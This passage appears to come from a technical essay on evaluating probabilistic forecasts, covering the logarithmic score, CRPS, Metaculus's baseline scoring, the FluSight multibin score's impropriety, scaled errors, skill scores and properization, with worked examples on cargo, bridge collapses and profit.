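The choice of scale also matters within a single question. Under the forecaster's honest cargo distribution, outcomes of 5 million and 0.8 million tonnes are equally far from the median in proportional terms, and the log scale gives each a penalty of 0.65. On the original scale, the penalty is 2.19 million tonnes for the high outcome and 0.85 million for the low one. If the port is mainly worried about running out of berths, the original scale reflects its losses better.

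Bosse and colleagues give a more striking example, in which two forecasters both expect a mean count of 10. One submits a narrow Poisson distribution, and the other a very wide geometric distribution that peaks at zero. If the count turns out to be 20, the wide forecast scores better on the original scale, with a CRPS of 7.7 against 8.2. On the scale $\ln(x+1)$ the narrow forecast scores better, with 0.53 against 0.62, even though it gave only a 0.3% chance to a count of 20 or more and the wide one gave 15%. The wide forecast does worse on the log scale because it puts a lot of probability near zero, which is far from 20 in proportional terms, and this outweighs the credit for giving large counts more probability. Bosse and colleagues describe the example as somewhat constructed, and in the European data the two scales mostly agreed about individual forecasts. An evaluator who worries about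 rare large outcomes should still be wary of the log scale.

They recommend using scores on the log scale alongside scores on the original scale. An evaluator can also add up scores from several transformations with fixed weights, since a sum of proper scores is proper. The total could, for example, give some credit for accuracy in tonnes and some for proportional accuracy. The weights make explicit how much the user cares about each, which is better than letting the units determine it, but someone has to ask the user. The logarithmic score, which is different from a score on the log scale, avoids the choice of scale. It depends only on the forecast density at the outcome, and the difference between two forecasters' scores is the same on every scale.

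## The logarithmic score of a predicted density

If the forecast density is $p$ and the outcome is $y$, the logarithmic score is

$$S(p,y)=-\ln p(y).$$

For a count, $p(y)$ is the probability of that number. The forecaster gives five bridge collapses a probability of 3.6%, so her penalty if five bridges collapse is 3.32. For the cargo, $p(y)$ is a probability per tonne. If the port handles 2.3 million tonnes, her density at that value is about one in three million per tonne, and her penalty is 14.91.

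### Why the honest density is the best report

The proof needs only the fact that $\ln t\le t-1$, with equality only at $t=1$. Suppose her belief is $q$ and she reports $p$. Her expected penalty exceeds the one she would get from reporting $q$ by

$$\int q(y)\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\,dy=-\int q(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,dy\;\ge\;\int q(y)\left(1-\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right)dy=1-\int_{q>0}p(y)\,dy\;\ge\;0.$$

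The first inequality is an equality only if $p=q$ at every outcome she thinks is possible. Any other report gives her a worse expected score, so the rule is strictly proper. Statisticians call the left-hand side the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $p$ from $q$.

The size of this loss depends on the kind of mistake. The forecaster's belief about profit is a distribution with a standard deviation of 20 million dollars. She would lose the following amounts, on average, by reporting a different distribution.

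| Reported standard deviation | Extra logarithmic score | Extra CRPS (millions of dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (twice the truth) | 0.32 | 1.83 |
| 10 (half the truth) | 0.81 | 0.92 |

The logarithmic score penalizes halving the spread 2.5 times as much as doubling it, while the CRPS penalizes halving it half as much as doubling it. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) gives a similar pair of forecasts, one too wide and one too narrow, that the two scores rank in opposite order.

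Du also argues that a score should depend only on the density at the outcome, a property called locality. The logarithmic score is essentially the only proper score for continuous quantities that has it. The CRPS doesn't, and Du objects that a forecast with two humps and nothing between them gets its best possible CRPS if the outcome lands in the empty middle, because the median is there.

There is a reasonable case for giving a forecast credit for probability placed close to the outcome. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* describes two forecasters who both give a 35% chance to a football match having two goals, and the match does have two. One puts the rest of the probability on nearby numbers and the other puts much of it far away. They get the same logarithmic score, although the first forecast would usually be more useful for making a decision. A port planner would probably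 want to give credit for near misses, since berths built for 2.2 million tonnes mostly serve 2.3 million too.

### Changing the unit or the scale

Let $g$ be a smooth, strictly increasing function, and let $z=g(y)$. A small interval of width $dy$ becomes one of width $g'(y)\,dy$ and contains the same probability, so the density on the new scale is $p(y)/g'(y)$. The penalty becomes

$$-\ln\frac{p(y)}{g'(y)}=-\ln p(y)+\ln g'(y).$$

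The added term depends on the outcome but not on the forecast, so it is the same for every forecaster on the question. Suppose the forecaster reports a standard deviation of 0.5 in natural logs, and a rival reports the same median cargo but a standard deviation of 1. If the port handles 2.3 million tonnes, their penalties are as follows.

| Scale | Forecaster | Rival | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
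| Tonnes | 14.913 | 15.577 | 0.664 |
| Millions of tonnes | 1.098 | 1.762 | 0.664 |
| Natural log of tonnes | 0.265 | 0.929 | 0.664 |

The difference of 0.664 means that she gave the outcome $e^{0.664}=1.94$ times the density her rival did. In a betting market where each bets according to their own forecast, differences in logarithmic score determine how fast one bettor's wealth grows relative to the other's. With base-2 logarithms, a difference of 1 is one bit and means that one forecast gave the outcome twice the density the other did.

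Unlike the logarithmic score, the CRPS can rank two forecasts differently when the forecast quantity is transformed. Du compares two forecasts of wind speed, then converts them into equivalent forecasts of wind power, which is proportional to the cube of the speed. The forecast with the better CRPS changes at a wind speed of 11.5 when speed is scored, but at 11.935 when power is scored. For any speed in between, the better forecast depends on which quantity the evaluator scores.

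Because of this, the logarithmic score solves part of the units problem. If everyone answers every question, a change from tonnes to kilotonnes shifts all the totals by the same amount, so it can't reverse the order of Ana and Ben. A given proportional gain in density also earns the same credit on every question. The added penalty for misjudging a standard deviation by a factor of two, shown in the table above, would be the same for any normally distributed quantity (Bolin and Wallin's local scale invariance is a version of this property). In simulated worlds, an evaluator can subtract the penalty of the true distribution, and the avoidable error that remains has no unit and needs no further scaling.

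The raw average is still meaningless on its own. The honest forecaster expects a penalty of 15.2 on the cargo in tonnes or 1.4 in millions of tonnes, 18.2 on the profit in dollars or 4.4 in millions of dollars, and 1.7 on the bridges. Someone who skips the profit question will look better than someone who answers it in dollars, whatever their skill. A reader also can't tell whether 4.4 is a good score without knowing how a rival did.

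Subtracting the score of a reference forecast $b$ on the same question solves this:

$$-\ln p(y)-(-\ln b(y))=-\ln\frac{p(y)}{b(y)}.$$

The unit cancels because both densities are per tonne. Since the subtracted term doesn't depend on the forecaster's report, the result is still strictly proper, unlike the ratio-based skill scores that Gneiting and Raftery warn about. However, this score requires someone to choose $b$.

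### Metaculus and the width of the range

Metaculus, a website where the public forecasts thousands of questions, uses a flat distribution as the reference. Its scores run the other way, so in this subsection higher is better. The question writer sets a range, and Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a baseline score that compares the forecaster's density with a uniform one over that range. For a range of width $R$ with the whole baseline inside it, the score is

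$$100\times\frac{\ln p(y)-\ln(1/R)}{2}=50\ln\big(R\,p(y)\big).$$

The divisor of 2 follows from the published limits. Metaculus adds a uniform density of height 0.01 to every forecast, measured on an axis where the whole range has length 1, so the worst possible score is $50\ln 0.01=-230$. Metaculus also limits the density to about 35. The best possible score of +183 corresponds to a density 39 times the baseline's, which would match that limit if the baseline reserved a tenth of its probability for outcomes beyond the range.

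The site chose its scaling so that average scores on yes/no and continuous questions would be similar, and as of November 2023 both averaged +13. But the extremes are very different, and a forecaster can lose as many as 897 points on a yes/no question.

Doubling the range adds $50\ln 2\approx35$ points to the score of every forecast that lies well inside it. These are the scores a forecaster should expect for honestly reporting the same belief about the cargo, under four ways of writing the question.

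| Range | Axis | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 million tonnes | Linear | 44 |
| 0 to 20 million tonnes | Linear | 79 |
| 0 to 50 million tonnes | Linear | 125 |
| 10,000 to 50 million tonnes | Logarithmic | 71 |

The wide linear range gives such a high score because its baseline is implausible. The baseline assigns a 90% probability to more than 5 million tonnes, while the forecaster assigns 3%. Anyone who knows only that the port handles less than 5 million tonnes, and spreads their probability evenly below that, scores $50\ln10=115$ points. If the question's range were 0 to 5 million, the same forecast would score zero. A logarithmic axis gives every doubling the same baseline probability, which is a more plausible starting point for a quantity like cargo.

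None of this changes the difference between two people's scores on the same question, provided that neither reaches the limits on density. It matters when people answer different sets of questions. A forecaster gets zero for a question they skip, and *Metaculus introduces new forecast scores* describes a leaderboard that adds up baseline scores over all questions. On that leaderboard, a careless choice of range gives extra points to those who answer. Metaculus' peer score compares forecasters with each other, which cancels the baseline and, with it, the effect of the range.

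A wide range can also prevent a forecaster from submitting her honest forecast. Her density for the second port, where long contracts keep the cargo predictable, peaks at about 4 per million tonnes. If the range is wider than 8.8 million tonnes, that peak multiplied by the width of the range exceeds the limit of 35.

The floor also gives forecasters a small incentive to misreport their beliefs. If the site scores $0.99p+0.01$ in place of a submitted density $p$, the forecaster does best by submitting something slightly sharper than what she believes, so that the mixture matches her belief. The mixture is never less than 99% of what she submitted, so submitting her actual belief lowers her expected score by at most $-50\ln0.99$, or about half a point.

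Outcomes beyond the range have no density, so Metaculus scores them as if they answered the yes/no question "Will the value be above the upper bound?" If the cargo question's range stopped at 4 million tonnes, any higher outcome, whether 4.1 million or 40 million, would be scored on the 8.3% the forecaster gives to everything above the bound. Metaculus' *numerical question updates* introduced these open ends with the example of a question about supersonic transport, where any date after 2030 would earn the same points and could count as "never". Honest reporting is still the best strategy, because the proof above also holds when one part of the integral is a single lump of probability.

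### Lumps, spikes and missing densities

The same method handles a quantity that may be exactly zero. Suppose a planned port has a 30% chance of never opening, and otherwise its cargo follows the lognormal belief. The evaluator can announce in advance that zero will be scored by its probability and all other values by their density. The penalty is $-\ln0.3=1.20$ if the port stays shut, and 15.27, with cargo measured in tonnes, if it opens and handles 2.3 million tonnes. These two penalties aren't comparable with each other, but both forecasters are scored on the same outcome, so the difference between their penalties is still meaningful. The reference forecast must also give zero a positive probability, or the comparison with it is infinite if the port stays shut.

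Any probability concentrated on a single point has infinite density, so if the evaluator forgets to announce the lump and zero occurs, a forecaster who put 1% on exactly zero gets the same unlimited reward as one who put 90% there.

Rounding causes the same trouble in quantities that look continuous. If a port publishes its cargo to the nearest 100,000 tonnes, a forecaster can concentrate the probability of each step in a spike one tonne wide at the round number. This multiplies the density by 100,000 and improves the score by 11.5, without requiring any knowledge of shipping. In *Closed lower bound questions are misleading in UI vs API*, a discussion among Metaculus users and staff, a user works out something similar for a quantity that could only be 0, 1 or 2 but had been posted as a continuous question. Forecasters could maximise their score by concentrating a third of the probability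 at each value. Scoring the probability of the whole rounding interval fixes the problem. For questions set up as discrete, Metaculus scores the probability of the outcome itself, with a floor of 0.01 divided by the number of possible outcomes inside the range.

An honest forecaster who is nearly certain can earn a very large reward. Each halving of the standard deviation improves the expected score by 0.69, without limit. A forecaster who has seen a draft of the port's annual report and knows the cargo to within a tonne or so expects a penalty of 1.4 when the cargo is measured in tonnes, against 15.2 for the honest forecaster who hasn't seen it. The difference on that one question outweighs 20 questions won by the margin of 0.664 above. Whether this is a flaw depends on the contest, but most organisers don't want to reward finding a leaked number that much, which is one reason for Metaculus'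 limit on density.

The logarithmic score can also give an infinite penalty. If a forecaster spreads her probability evenly only over profits from −28 to 38 million dollars, and the firm earns 39 million, her average penalty becomes infinite and stays infinite however good her later forecasts are. A thin-tailed density gets a very large penalty when the outcome falls far out in its tails, so the score is very sensitive to outliers.

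Organisers often cap the penalty at 10. *Evaluation of an open forecasting challenge*, which covers county-level forecasts of West Nile virus disease in 2020, did this, and so did the US influenza competitions discussed below. As *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* points out, the cap makes the score improper. If a forecaster believes that an outcome has a small probability $q$, reporting zero for it raises her expected penalty by about $q(10+\ln q)$, but she can then raise the other probabilities, which lowers it by about $q$. She gains if $-\ln q$ exceeds 9, so the score rewards her for calling an outcome impossible when she thinks it has less than a 0.012% chance. The distortion is small in ordinary use.

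A forecast given as quantiles or samples has no density, so the evaluator has to invent one. If the evaluator spreads the probability evenly between neighbouring quantiles of the forecaster's five for cargo, measured in millions of tonnes, an outcome of 2.3 million gets a penalty of 1.16, close to the 1.10 that her true density would give. For an outcome of 5.0 million, the evaluator knows only that 5% of her probability lies above 4.55 million. Spreading it evenly up to 10 million gives a penalty of 4.69, while her true density gives 3.51. The evaluator's guess about the tail adds 1.18 to her penalty, more than she would have gained by beating her rival on an ordinary outcome.

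When a forecast consists of samples, the *scoringutils* package fits a smooth curve to them to estimate the logarithmic score, and the estimate can be quite inaccurate if there are few samples. The package doesn't compute this score from samples of a count, because the smoothing may work poorly for whole numbers.

### Crediting near misses in the influenza competitions

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run FluSight, a series of influenza forecasting competitions, since the 2013/14 season. For several years, the main quantity that teams forecast was the percentage of outpatient visits that involved influenza-like symptoms. They divided their probability among bins 0.1 percentage points wide. They also forecast the season's starting week, its peak week and the percentage at the peak.

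A plain logarithmic score on such narrow bins looks harsh. A team that put most of its probability on 2.3% gets little credit if the final figure is 2.4%, and the figures were often revised afterwards. So the organisers counted neighbouring bins as well. In the 2015–16 season, *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016* added the probabilities of the correct bin and one on each side before taking the logarithm. Later seasons counted five bins on each side for the percentages and one week on each side for the timing. With $d$ neighbours on each side, the penalty is

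$$-\ln\sum_{i=-d}^{d}p_{y+i}.$$

Defenders of this "multibin" score argued that it measured accuracy of practical significance and was less sensitive to the revisions.

It isn't proper, and Bracher (2021), in *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score*, explains why with a neat identity. Blur the forecast by replacing each bin's probability with the average over its window of $2d+1$ bins, and call the result $\tilde p$. The sum in the formula is then $(2d+1)\,\tilde p_y$, so the penalty equals

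$$-\ln\tilde p_y-\ln(2d+1).$$

The second term is a constant, so the multibin score is equivalent to the ordinary logarithmic score of the blurred forecast. The ordinary score is proper, so a forecaster does best in expectation when the blurred forecast matches her belief, which requires her to submit a forecast sharper than her belief.

Bracher calculates the expected penalty for several beliefs about the week of the peak, under a score that also credits the probability given to the weeks just before and after the true one. If a forecaster thinks weeks 3, 4 and 5 are equally likely, reporting that belief has an expected penalty of 0.270. Reporting certainty in week 4 instead has a penalty of zero whichever of the three is the peak.

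The distortion can go beyond overconfidence, to the point where her best report gives no probability to the week she thinks most likely. Suppose she gives week 4 a probability of one third and weeks 2, 3, 5 and 6 one sixth each. Her best report is then half on week 3 and half on week 5, which cuts her expected penalty from 0.637 to 0.462. If she instead puts 60% on week 2 and the rest on the four weeks after it, her best report is about 91% on week 3 and 9% on week 5.

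To see how much this mattered in practice, Bracher took the national forecasts that a Los Alamos National Laboratory team submitted in 2016/17 and replaced each with the report that had the lowest expected penalty for a forecaster who believed the original. The average penalty fell for every target.

| Target | Forecasts as submitted | Distorted forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage, 1 week ahead | 0.30 | 0.19 |
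| Percentage, 2 weeks ahead | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Percentage, 3 weeks ahead | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Percentage, 4 weeks ahead | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Week of onset | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Week of peak | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Percentage at peak | 0.62 | 0.59 |

These gains were measured against actual outcomes and required only information the team already had. The distorted one-week forecasts consisted of separate spikes, which would have been of little use to a health official. Bracher strongly doubts that any team gamed the score on purpose. But teams commonly tune their models to the competition's score, and tuning can produce such spikes unintentionally.

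Bracher first made the argument in a 2019 letter to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Nicholas Reich and colleagues, who had run a large comparison of FluSight models and had already acknowledged that the score was improper, replied by defending scores that public health officials can interpret. From the 2019–20 season, the competition counted only the probability of the observed bin. In *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units*, Turtle, Riley and colleagues (2021) attribute this change to the exchange. According to *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno*, the competition kept the cut-off at 10, so the new score was still slightly improper.

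The organisers could have been lenient and still used a proper score. They could have fixed wider bins in advance and used the ordinary logarithmic score on those, although a forecast just over the edge of a bin would then get no credit. Or they could have used the CRPS, which gives credit for closeness without bins.

Fixed bins also bring back a problem of scale. Turtle and colleagues found that seasons with more influenza tended to score worse, because the same proportional uncertainty covers more bins when the numbers are high. Before comparing their own data with the CDC's, they rescaled the bins so that both series peaked in the same bin. Someone must still choose the bin width, which plays the same role here as a unit.

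When FluSight resumed in 2021/22 after a year's gap, it asked for forecasts of hospital admissions, which vary greatly between states. Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*, therefore score the two periods differently. For the earlier seasons they take the exponential of the average logarithmic score, which gives a typical probability that forecasts assigned to what happened. For the later seasons they use the weighted interval score on log-transformed admissions, relative to a baseline model.

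That choice avoids densities and bins, but CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* describes combining the interval scores with a geometric mean to compare models with missing forecasts more directly. The description suggests that the mean is taken over individual forecasts. If so, it rewards overconfidence, as the logarithm of the CRPS does.

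## Dividing a score by a measure of scale

FluSight's evaluators divide a model's interval score by a baseline model's. Other evaluators divide by how much the quantity varied in the past, by a typical range or by the outcomes. All of these methods cancel the unit, but only some leave the forecaster's incentives unchanged.

If the divisor is a constant $c$, the expected penalty for reporting $P$ is $S(P,Q)/c$, which is lowest at the same report as $S(P,Q)$. If the divisor depends on the outcome, as in percentage error, outcomes with a small divisor get more weight, which pulls the best report towards them. If the divisor depends on the forecast's own spread, the forecaster has a reason to change that spread, so the score needs a correction term.

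### Scaling factors fixed in advance

Hyndman and Koehler proposed the mean absolute scaled error as a replacement for percentage error. The evaluator takes the past values $y_1,\dots,y_n$, works out how wrong a forecast of "the same as last time" would have been on average, and divides new errors by the result:

$$c=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=2}^{n}\lvert y_t-y_{t-1}\rvert.$$

Suppose that from one year to the next, on average, the port's cargo has changed by 800,000 tonnes, the number of bridge collapses by 1.6, and the firm's profit by 20 million dollars.

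| | Average past change | Ana's scaled error | Ben's scaled error | Honest forecaster's expected scaled error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo | 800,000 tonnes | 0.13 | 0.14 | 1.08 |
| Bridge collapses | 1.6 | 1.88 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Profit | 20 million dollars | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Average | | 1.17 | 0.42 | 0.85 |

Ben now wins in every unit. The method divides by changes rather than levels, so it works with zeros and losses and gives the same answer in Celsius and Fahrenheit. The best forecast to report is still the median.

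The three questions also count about equally here, but only because the forecaster's uncertainty matches the past variation. If the second port had signed its long contracts last year, its history would be as volatile as the first port's, but the honest forecaster would expect an error of only 80,000 tonnes, or 0.1 after scaling. That question would get too little weight, just as a quantity that used to be stable and has become volatile gets too much.

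The M5 competition of 2020, a successor to the M-competition, similarly scaled scores for forecasts of Walmart's daily sales. It divided squared errors by the average squared day-to-day change in past sales, and quantile scores by the average absolute change. The organisers chose squared errors for the single-number forecasts because many products sold nothing on most days, and absolute error would have rewarded forecasting the median, zero, for those products. They then deliberately weighted each series by its recent sales in dollars, whereas raw averages weight series unintentionally.

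An evaluator with no historical data can divide by a fixed range for each type of question. The June 2026 edition of *ForecastBench-Sim* divides the CRPS by 40 for numbers of cities, 60 for technologies and 2,000 for treasuries. These ranges match the ones its human participants saw, so human and model scores are on one scale. But each range stays the same however far ahead a question looks, and later outcomes are harder to predict. Across nine models, the average scaled score rose from 0.134 at 30 turns ahead to 0.639 at 210 turns, so the longest-horizon questions counted nearly five times as much as the shortest.

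A later edition of *ForecastBench-Sim* chooses its constants more carefully, with a different method for each simulator:

| Simulator | Divisor for the avoidable error |
|---|---|
| City-building game | The quantity's average over the city's own history, or a preset minimum if that is larger (10,000 people, 10 on the traffic scale, and 40 on the scales for crime, land value and pollution) |
| Strategy game | One constant per type of question, such as 30 for a civilization's cities, 300 for its territory and 4 for the number of wonders built in the world |
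| Disease model | 200 people for forecasts to day 40 and 300 people for forecasts to day 60 |

For each question type, the strategy game's constant is the median width of the true 5% to 95% range across questions of that type, rounded to one significant figure. Although the constants depend on future outcomes, they don't give any replay extra weight, because the benchmark scores each forecast against 1,000 replays of the same game and uses the same constant for all of them. Each median is also taken over at least 15 questions, so any one question has little influence on it.

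### Dividing by the outcomes

Dividing a score by a port's outcome for the year has the same problems as percentage error. Many time series evaluations divide by an average of outcomes instead, usually the mean absolute value of the series over the period being forecast. Williams, Ashok and colleagues (2025) point out in *Context is Key*, a benchmark of forecasts that need both numbers and text, that the resulting score is no longer proper and is much larger for series close to zero.

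Averaging reduces the first fault if the outcomes are independent. Suppose the forecaster predicts cargo for each of twelve months, with the same proportional uncertainty as in her yearly forecast ($s=0.5$). Each month is then a small part of the divisor, and her best report is only about 2% below her median. But if her uncertainty is about how busy the whole year will be, the months will all be high or all low together. The average of the twelve is then as uncertain as any one of them, and her best report is 22% below the median, as under ordinary percentage error.

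Hydrologists commonly divide by the spread of the outcomes. The Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which they use to judge forecasts of river flow, is one minus the ratio

$$\frac{\sum_i (x_i-y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2},$$

where $\bar y$ is the average of the observed flows. A ratio below 1 means that the forecasts beat a constant forecast of that average. Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2026), in *Learning with the Nash-Sutcliffe loss*, show that the best report is a weighted mean in which each possible future counts in inverse proportion to its spread. Forecasters should therefore play down the futures in which the river varies most.

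For example, suppose a forecaster thinks next year's winter and spring flows are equally likely to be 9 and 11 (a calm year) or 10 and 50 (a flood year). The denominator is 2 in the calm year and 800 in the flood year, so squared errors in the calm year get 400 times the weight. Her mean forecast for spring is 30.5, but she minimizes her expected ratio by reporting 11.1. Her expected ratio is about 95 if she reports her means for both seasons, and about 0.95 if she reports the values that minimize it.

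Scoring more rivers doesn't reduce the distortion, because each river has its own divisor and is distorted in the same way. Longer series do reduce it. Tyralis and Papacharalampous prove that the best report approaches the ordinary mean as a series grows, provided that the spread of the series becomes predictable. The best report also equals the mean if the forecaster's beliefs are symmetric around a constant level. Some hydrologists add a constant to the denominator, which limits the extreme weights without removing them. With a constant of 100, the best spring forecast in the example is 15.

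### Skill scores on one question

A skill score compares a forecaster's average penalty $\bar S$ with the average penalty $\bar S_{\text{ref}}$ of a reference forecast on the same questions:

$$1-\frac{\bar S}{\bar S_{\text{ref}}}.$$

The skill score is 0 for a forecaster who only matches the reference and 1 for a perfect one. People find it easy to interpret. Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons*, point out that a 10% improvement might justify adopting a new method and a 1% improvement might not. Bolin and Wallin also mention that a good reference forecast already reflects how hard each question is. Dividing by the reference's penalty could therefore give hard and easy questions similar weight, unlike dividing by the size of the quantities.

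On a single question, however, the reference's penalty depends only on the outcome, so dividing a score by that penalty multiplies the score by a function of the outcome. Suppose a port will handle 3 million tonnes if a shipping line decides to use it and 2 million if not. The forecaster thinks 3 million tonnes has a 40% chance, and the reference forecast gives it 20%. A forecast that gives 3 million probability $p$ has a CRPS of $p^2$ million tonnes if the port handles 2 million and $(1-p)^2$ million if it handles 3 million.

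| Reported chance of 3 million | CRPS if cargo is 2 million | CRPS if cargo is 3 million | Expected CRPS | Expected ratio to reference | Expected difference from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (honest) | 160,000 | 360,000 | 240,000 | 2.63 | −40,000 |
| 20% (same as reference) | 40,000 | 640,000 | 280,000 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 4% | 1,600 | 921,600 | 369,600 | 0.60 | +89,600 |

The reference's penalty is 16 times smaller if the cargo is 2 million, so each tonne of the forecaster's own penalty then lowers her skill score by 16 times as much. She maximizes her expected skill score by forecasting as if the odds of 2 million were 16 times higher than she thinks. She thinks they are 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1, so she forecasts odds of 24 to 1, which is a 4% chance of 3 million. This is further from her belief than the reference forecast is. Her expected skill score is 0.40 with this forecast and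 −1.63 if she reports what she believes.

Subtracting the reference's penalty avoids the problem, as it does for the logarithmic score. It lowers every expected CRPS in the table by 280,000 tonnes, so the honest report still has the lowest. According to *Variable transformations in consistent loss functions*, multiplying a point forecast's penalty by a positive constant or adding a function of the outcome doesn't change which report is best. Except under the logarithmic score, the difference is still in tonnes, but an evaluator can divide it by a constant. The later edition of *ForecastBench-Sim* subtracts first and then divides.

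### Skill scores on many questions

The distortion shrinks if the evaluator sums the penalties over many questions before dividing. Suppose there are several ports like this one, each waiting for a different shipping line, and the forecaster and the reference have the same beliefs about each.

| Number of independent ports | Report with the best expected skill score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4% |
| 10 | 33% |
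| 100 | 39.5% |

With 100 ports, the reference's penalty on any one port is a small part of the total, so that port's outcome hardly affects the divisor. This is true only if the evaluator averages the penalties across ports and then divides once. If she calculates a skill score for each port and averages the hundred scores, the best report is still 4%. It is also 4% if all the ports are waiting for the same shipping line, because their outcomes then move together and the total is as unpredictable as a single penalty.

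Critics and defenders of skill scores tend to have different quantities in mind. Critics ask which report has the best expected skill score on a finite set of questions. Tyralis and Papacharalampous recount that the meteorologist Allan Murphy found in 1973 that, for some skill scores, it isn't generally the honest one. Murphy left open the case of summing separate skill scores, which Tyralis and Papacharalampous settle for the Nash–Sutcliffe version. Gneiting and Raftery's warning that skill scores are improper, which Bolin and Wallin repeat, concerns the same quantity. A skill score computed from a finite sample is also a biased estimate of skill. In the port example, the honest forecaster's expected penalty is 14% below the reference's, but her expected skill score on one question is −163%.

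Defenders of this division consider the ratio of expected penalties. Pohle and colleagues show that this ratio ranks forecasters in the same order as their expected penalties, so it rewards honest forecasts whenever the underlying score does. The ratio of observed averages approaches it as the sample grows. Tyralis and Papacharalampous report a similar argument from Gneiting that a score and its skill score rank forecasting methods in the same order, which suggests that skill scores still reward honest forecasts when the sample is large.

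Both sides are right about the quantity they study. If everyone answers the same questions about one quantity, they all have the same divisor, so ranking by skill score gives the same order as ranking by average penalty, even on a small sample. But the skill score distorts a forecaster's incentives when she cares about its size, for example because the organisers pay in proportion to it or average it with her skill scores on other quantities.

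An evaluator with mixed units would want to compute a separate skill score for each quantity and average them, because a single ratio for cargo, bridges and profit together would still depend almost entirely on cargo. This is reasonable for quantities with long records, such as weekly hospital admissions in each state. It works badly for one-off questions, such as the number of deaths in a particular crash, where the single-question distortion applies in full.

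Even long records can leave a lot of uncertainty about skill. Pohle and colleagues compared two models of US growth, inflation and interest rates that differed only in whether their parameters could change over time. The more flexible model's density forecasts were about 6% better overall and 15% better at the shortest horizon. After correcting for testing many horizons at once, they found a statistically significant improvement only up to three quarters ahead.

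Skill scores are not meaningful for the logarithmic score, because its zero point depends on the unit. With the same two forecasts of a cargo of 2.3 million tonnes, one forecaster's score was 4% better than another's in tonnes, 38% better in millions of tonnes and 71% better on a log scale.

### Divisors close to zero

A fixed divisor can preserve the incentive to forecast honestly and still distort the average if it is tiny. Suppose a product sold one unit on one day of a 101-day history, and the divisor is the average absolute day-to-day change. That divisor is 0.02, because there were two changes of one unit in 100 steps. If sales then rise to ten a day and a forecaster predicts zero, the scaled error is 500, while errors on ordinary series are around 1. In an average over 500 series, this product would count about as much as all the others combined. If the product never sold, the divisor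 is zero and the score is undefined. The M5 organisers reduced the problem by ignoring the days before a product's first sale.

Minimum values, like those *ForecastBench-Sim* uses for its city-building game, are a simple solution. They don't affect incentives as long as the evaluator sets them before seeing the outcomes, but the weight of the smallest series depends on the minimum chosen, much as it depends on the offset on the log scale.

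Skill scores have a similar problem when the reference forecast is very good. If the reference is a draft of the port's annual report and is out by 1,000 tonnes, a forecaster who misses by 20,000 tonnes, or about 1%, gets a skill score of −19. One such question can cancel dozens of good results. For counts, the divisor can be exactly zero. Suppose the reference for the bridge question puts all its probability on two collapses, and the forecaster thinks there is a 27% chance of exactly two. If two bridges do collapse, any forecast that gives some probability to other numbers has an infinite ratio. She can avoid this risk only by copying the reference.

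### The scaled score in *Context is Key*

Williams and colleagues faced most of these problems at once in *Context is Key*, a benchmark of 71 forecasting tasks from areas such as electricity use, traffic and cash withdrawals. In some cases the true future is flat, often near zero, so they couldn't scale each case by its own outcomes. But they could generate extra cases of each task, so they took 25 from outside the benchmark, found the range from lowest to highest outcome in each, and divided the CRPS by the average of these ranges. Their table of the options' properties follows.

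| Score | Proper | Unchanged if all values shift by a constant | Unchanged if all values are multiplied by a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | Yes | Yes | No |
| CRPS divided by mean absolute outcome | No | No | Yes |
| CRPS skill score | No | Yes | Yes |
| *Context is Key* score | Only if the cases are independent | Yes | Yes |

The condition in the last row isn't fully met. The 25 extra cases can overlap in time with the benchmark's own cases, so a forecaster who expects an unusually volatile period should also expect a larger divisor. Williams and colleagues consider this much less serious than dividing by the outcomes being forecast. That seems right, because the overlap is partial and the divisor is an average of 25 ranges.

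Their score also gives extra weight to the time steps that the text bears on and adds a penalty for forecasts that break a stated constraint. Scaling didn't prevent large errors from dominating the average, since language models sometimes missed by several times the range of the true values. Their score was therefore capped at 5 for any forecast that was wrong by at least five times that range. Even with the cap, GPT-4o had the best average rank of all the methods (4.4) but a slightly worse average score (0.274) than Mixtral-8x7B (0.262), which had an average rank of 8.5.

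Capping the CRPS makes it improper, as capping does to the logarithmic score. Suppose the divisor is 1 and a forecaster thinks the outcome has a 60% chance of being 0 and a 40% chance of being 20. Without a cap, her expected CRPS is 4.8 if she reports this honestly and 8.0 if she claims to be certain of 0. With a cap of 5, it is 3.9 if she is honest and 2.0 if she claims certainty. The cap gives all large misses the same score, so she improves her expected score by claiming to be certain of the likelier outcome. This incentive probably had little effect on models built without knowledge of the cap, but it would affect a model trained on the capped score.

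### Repairing an improper score

Brehmer and Gneiting describe a general way to make an improper score proper, which they call properization. The evaluator doesn't score the submitted forecast $P$. Instead she works out the report $P^*$ that would be best, under the improper score $S$, for someone who believed $P$, and scores that:

$$S^*(P,y)=S(P^*,y).$$

This follows from the definition of $Q^*$ as the report with the lowest expected penalty under $Q$. If the forecaster believes $Q$ and submits it, the evaluator scores $Q^*$, making the adjustment she would otherwise make by hedging. If she submits anything else, the report the evaluator scores can't have a lower expected penalty.

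In the shipping example, the repaired score enters 4% for a forecaster who submits 40%, and her expected ratio is 0.60, the lowest available. Each submitted probability leads to a different entry, so the repaired score is strictly proper here. It still gives most weight to the outcome that the reference predicted well. Under the forecaster's beliefs, a submission of 20% has an expected ratio of 0.61, so the repaired score barely separates two forecasts whose expected CRPS differs by 40,000 tonnes.

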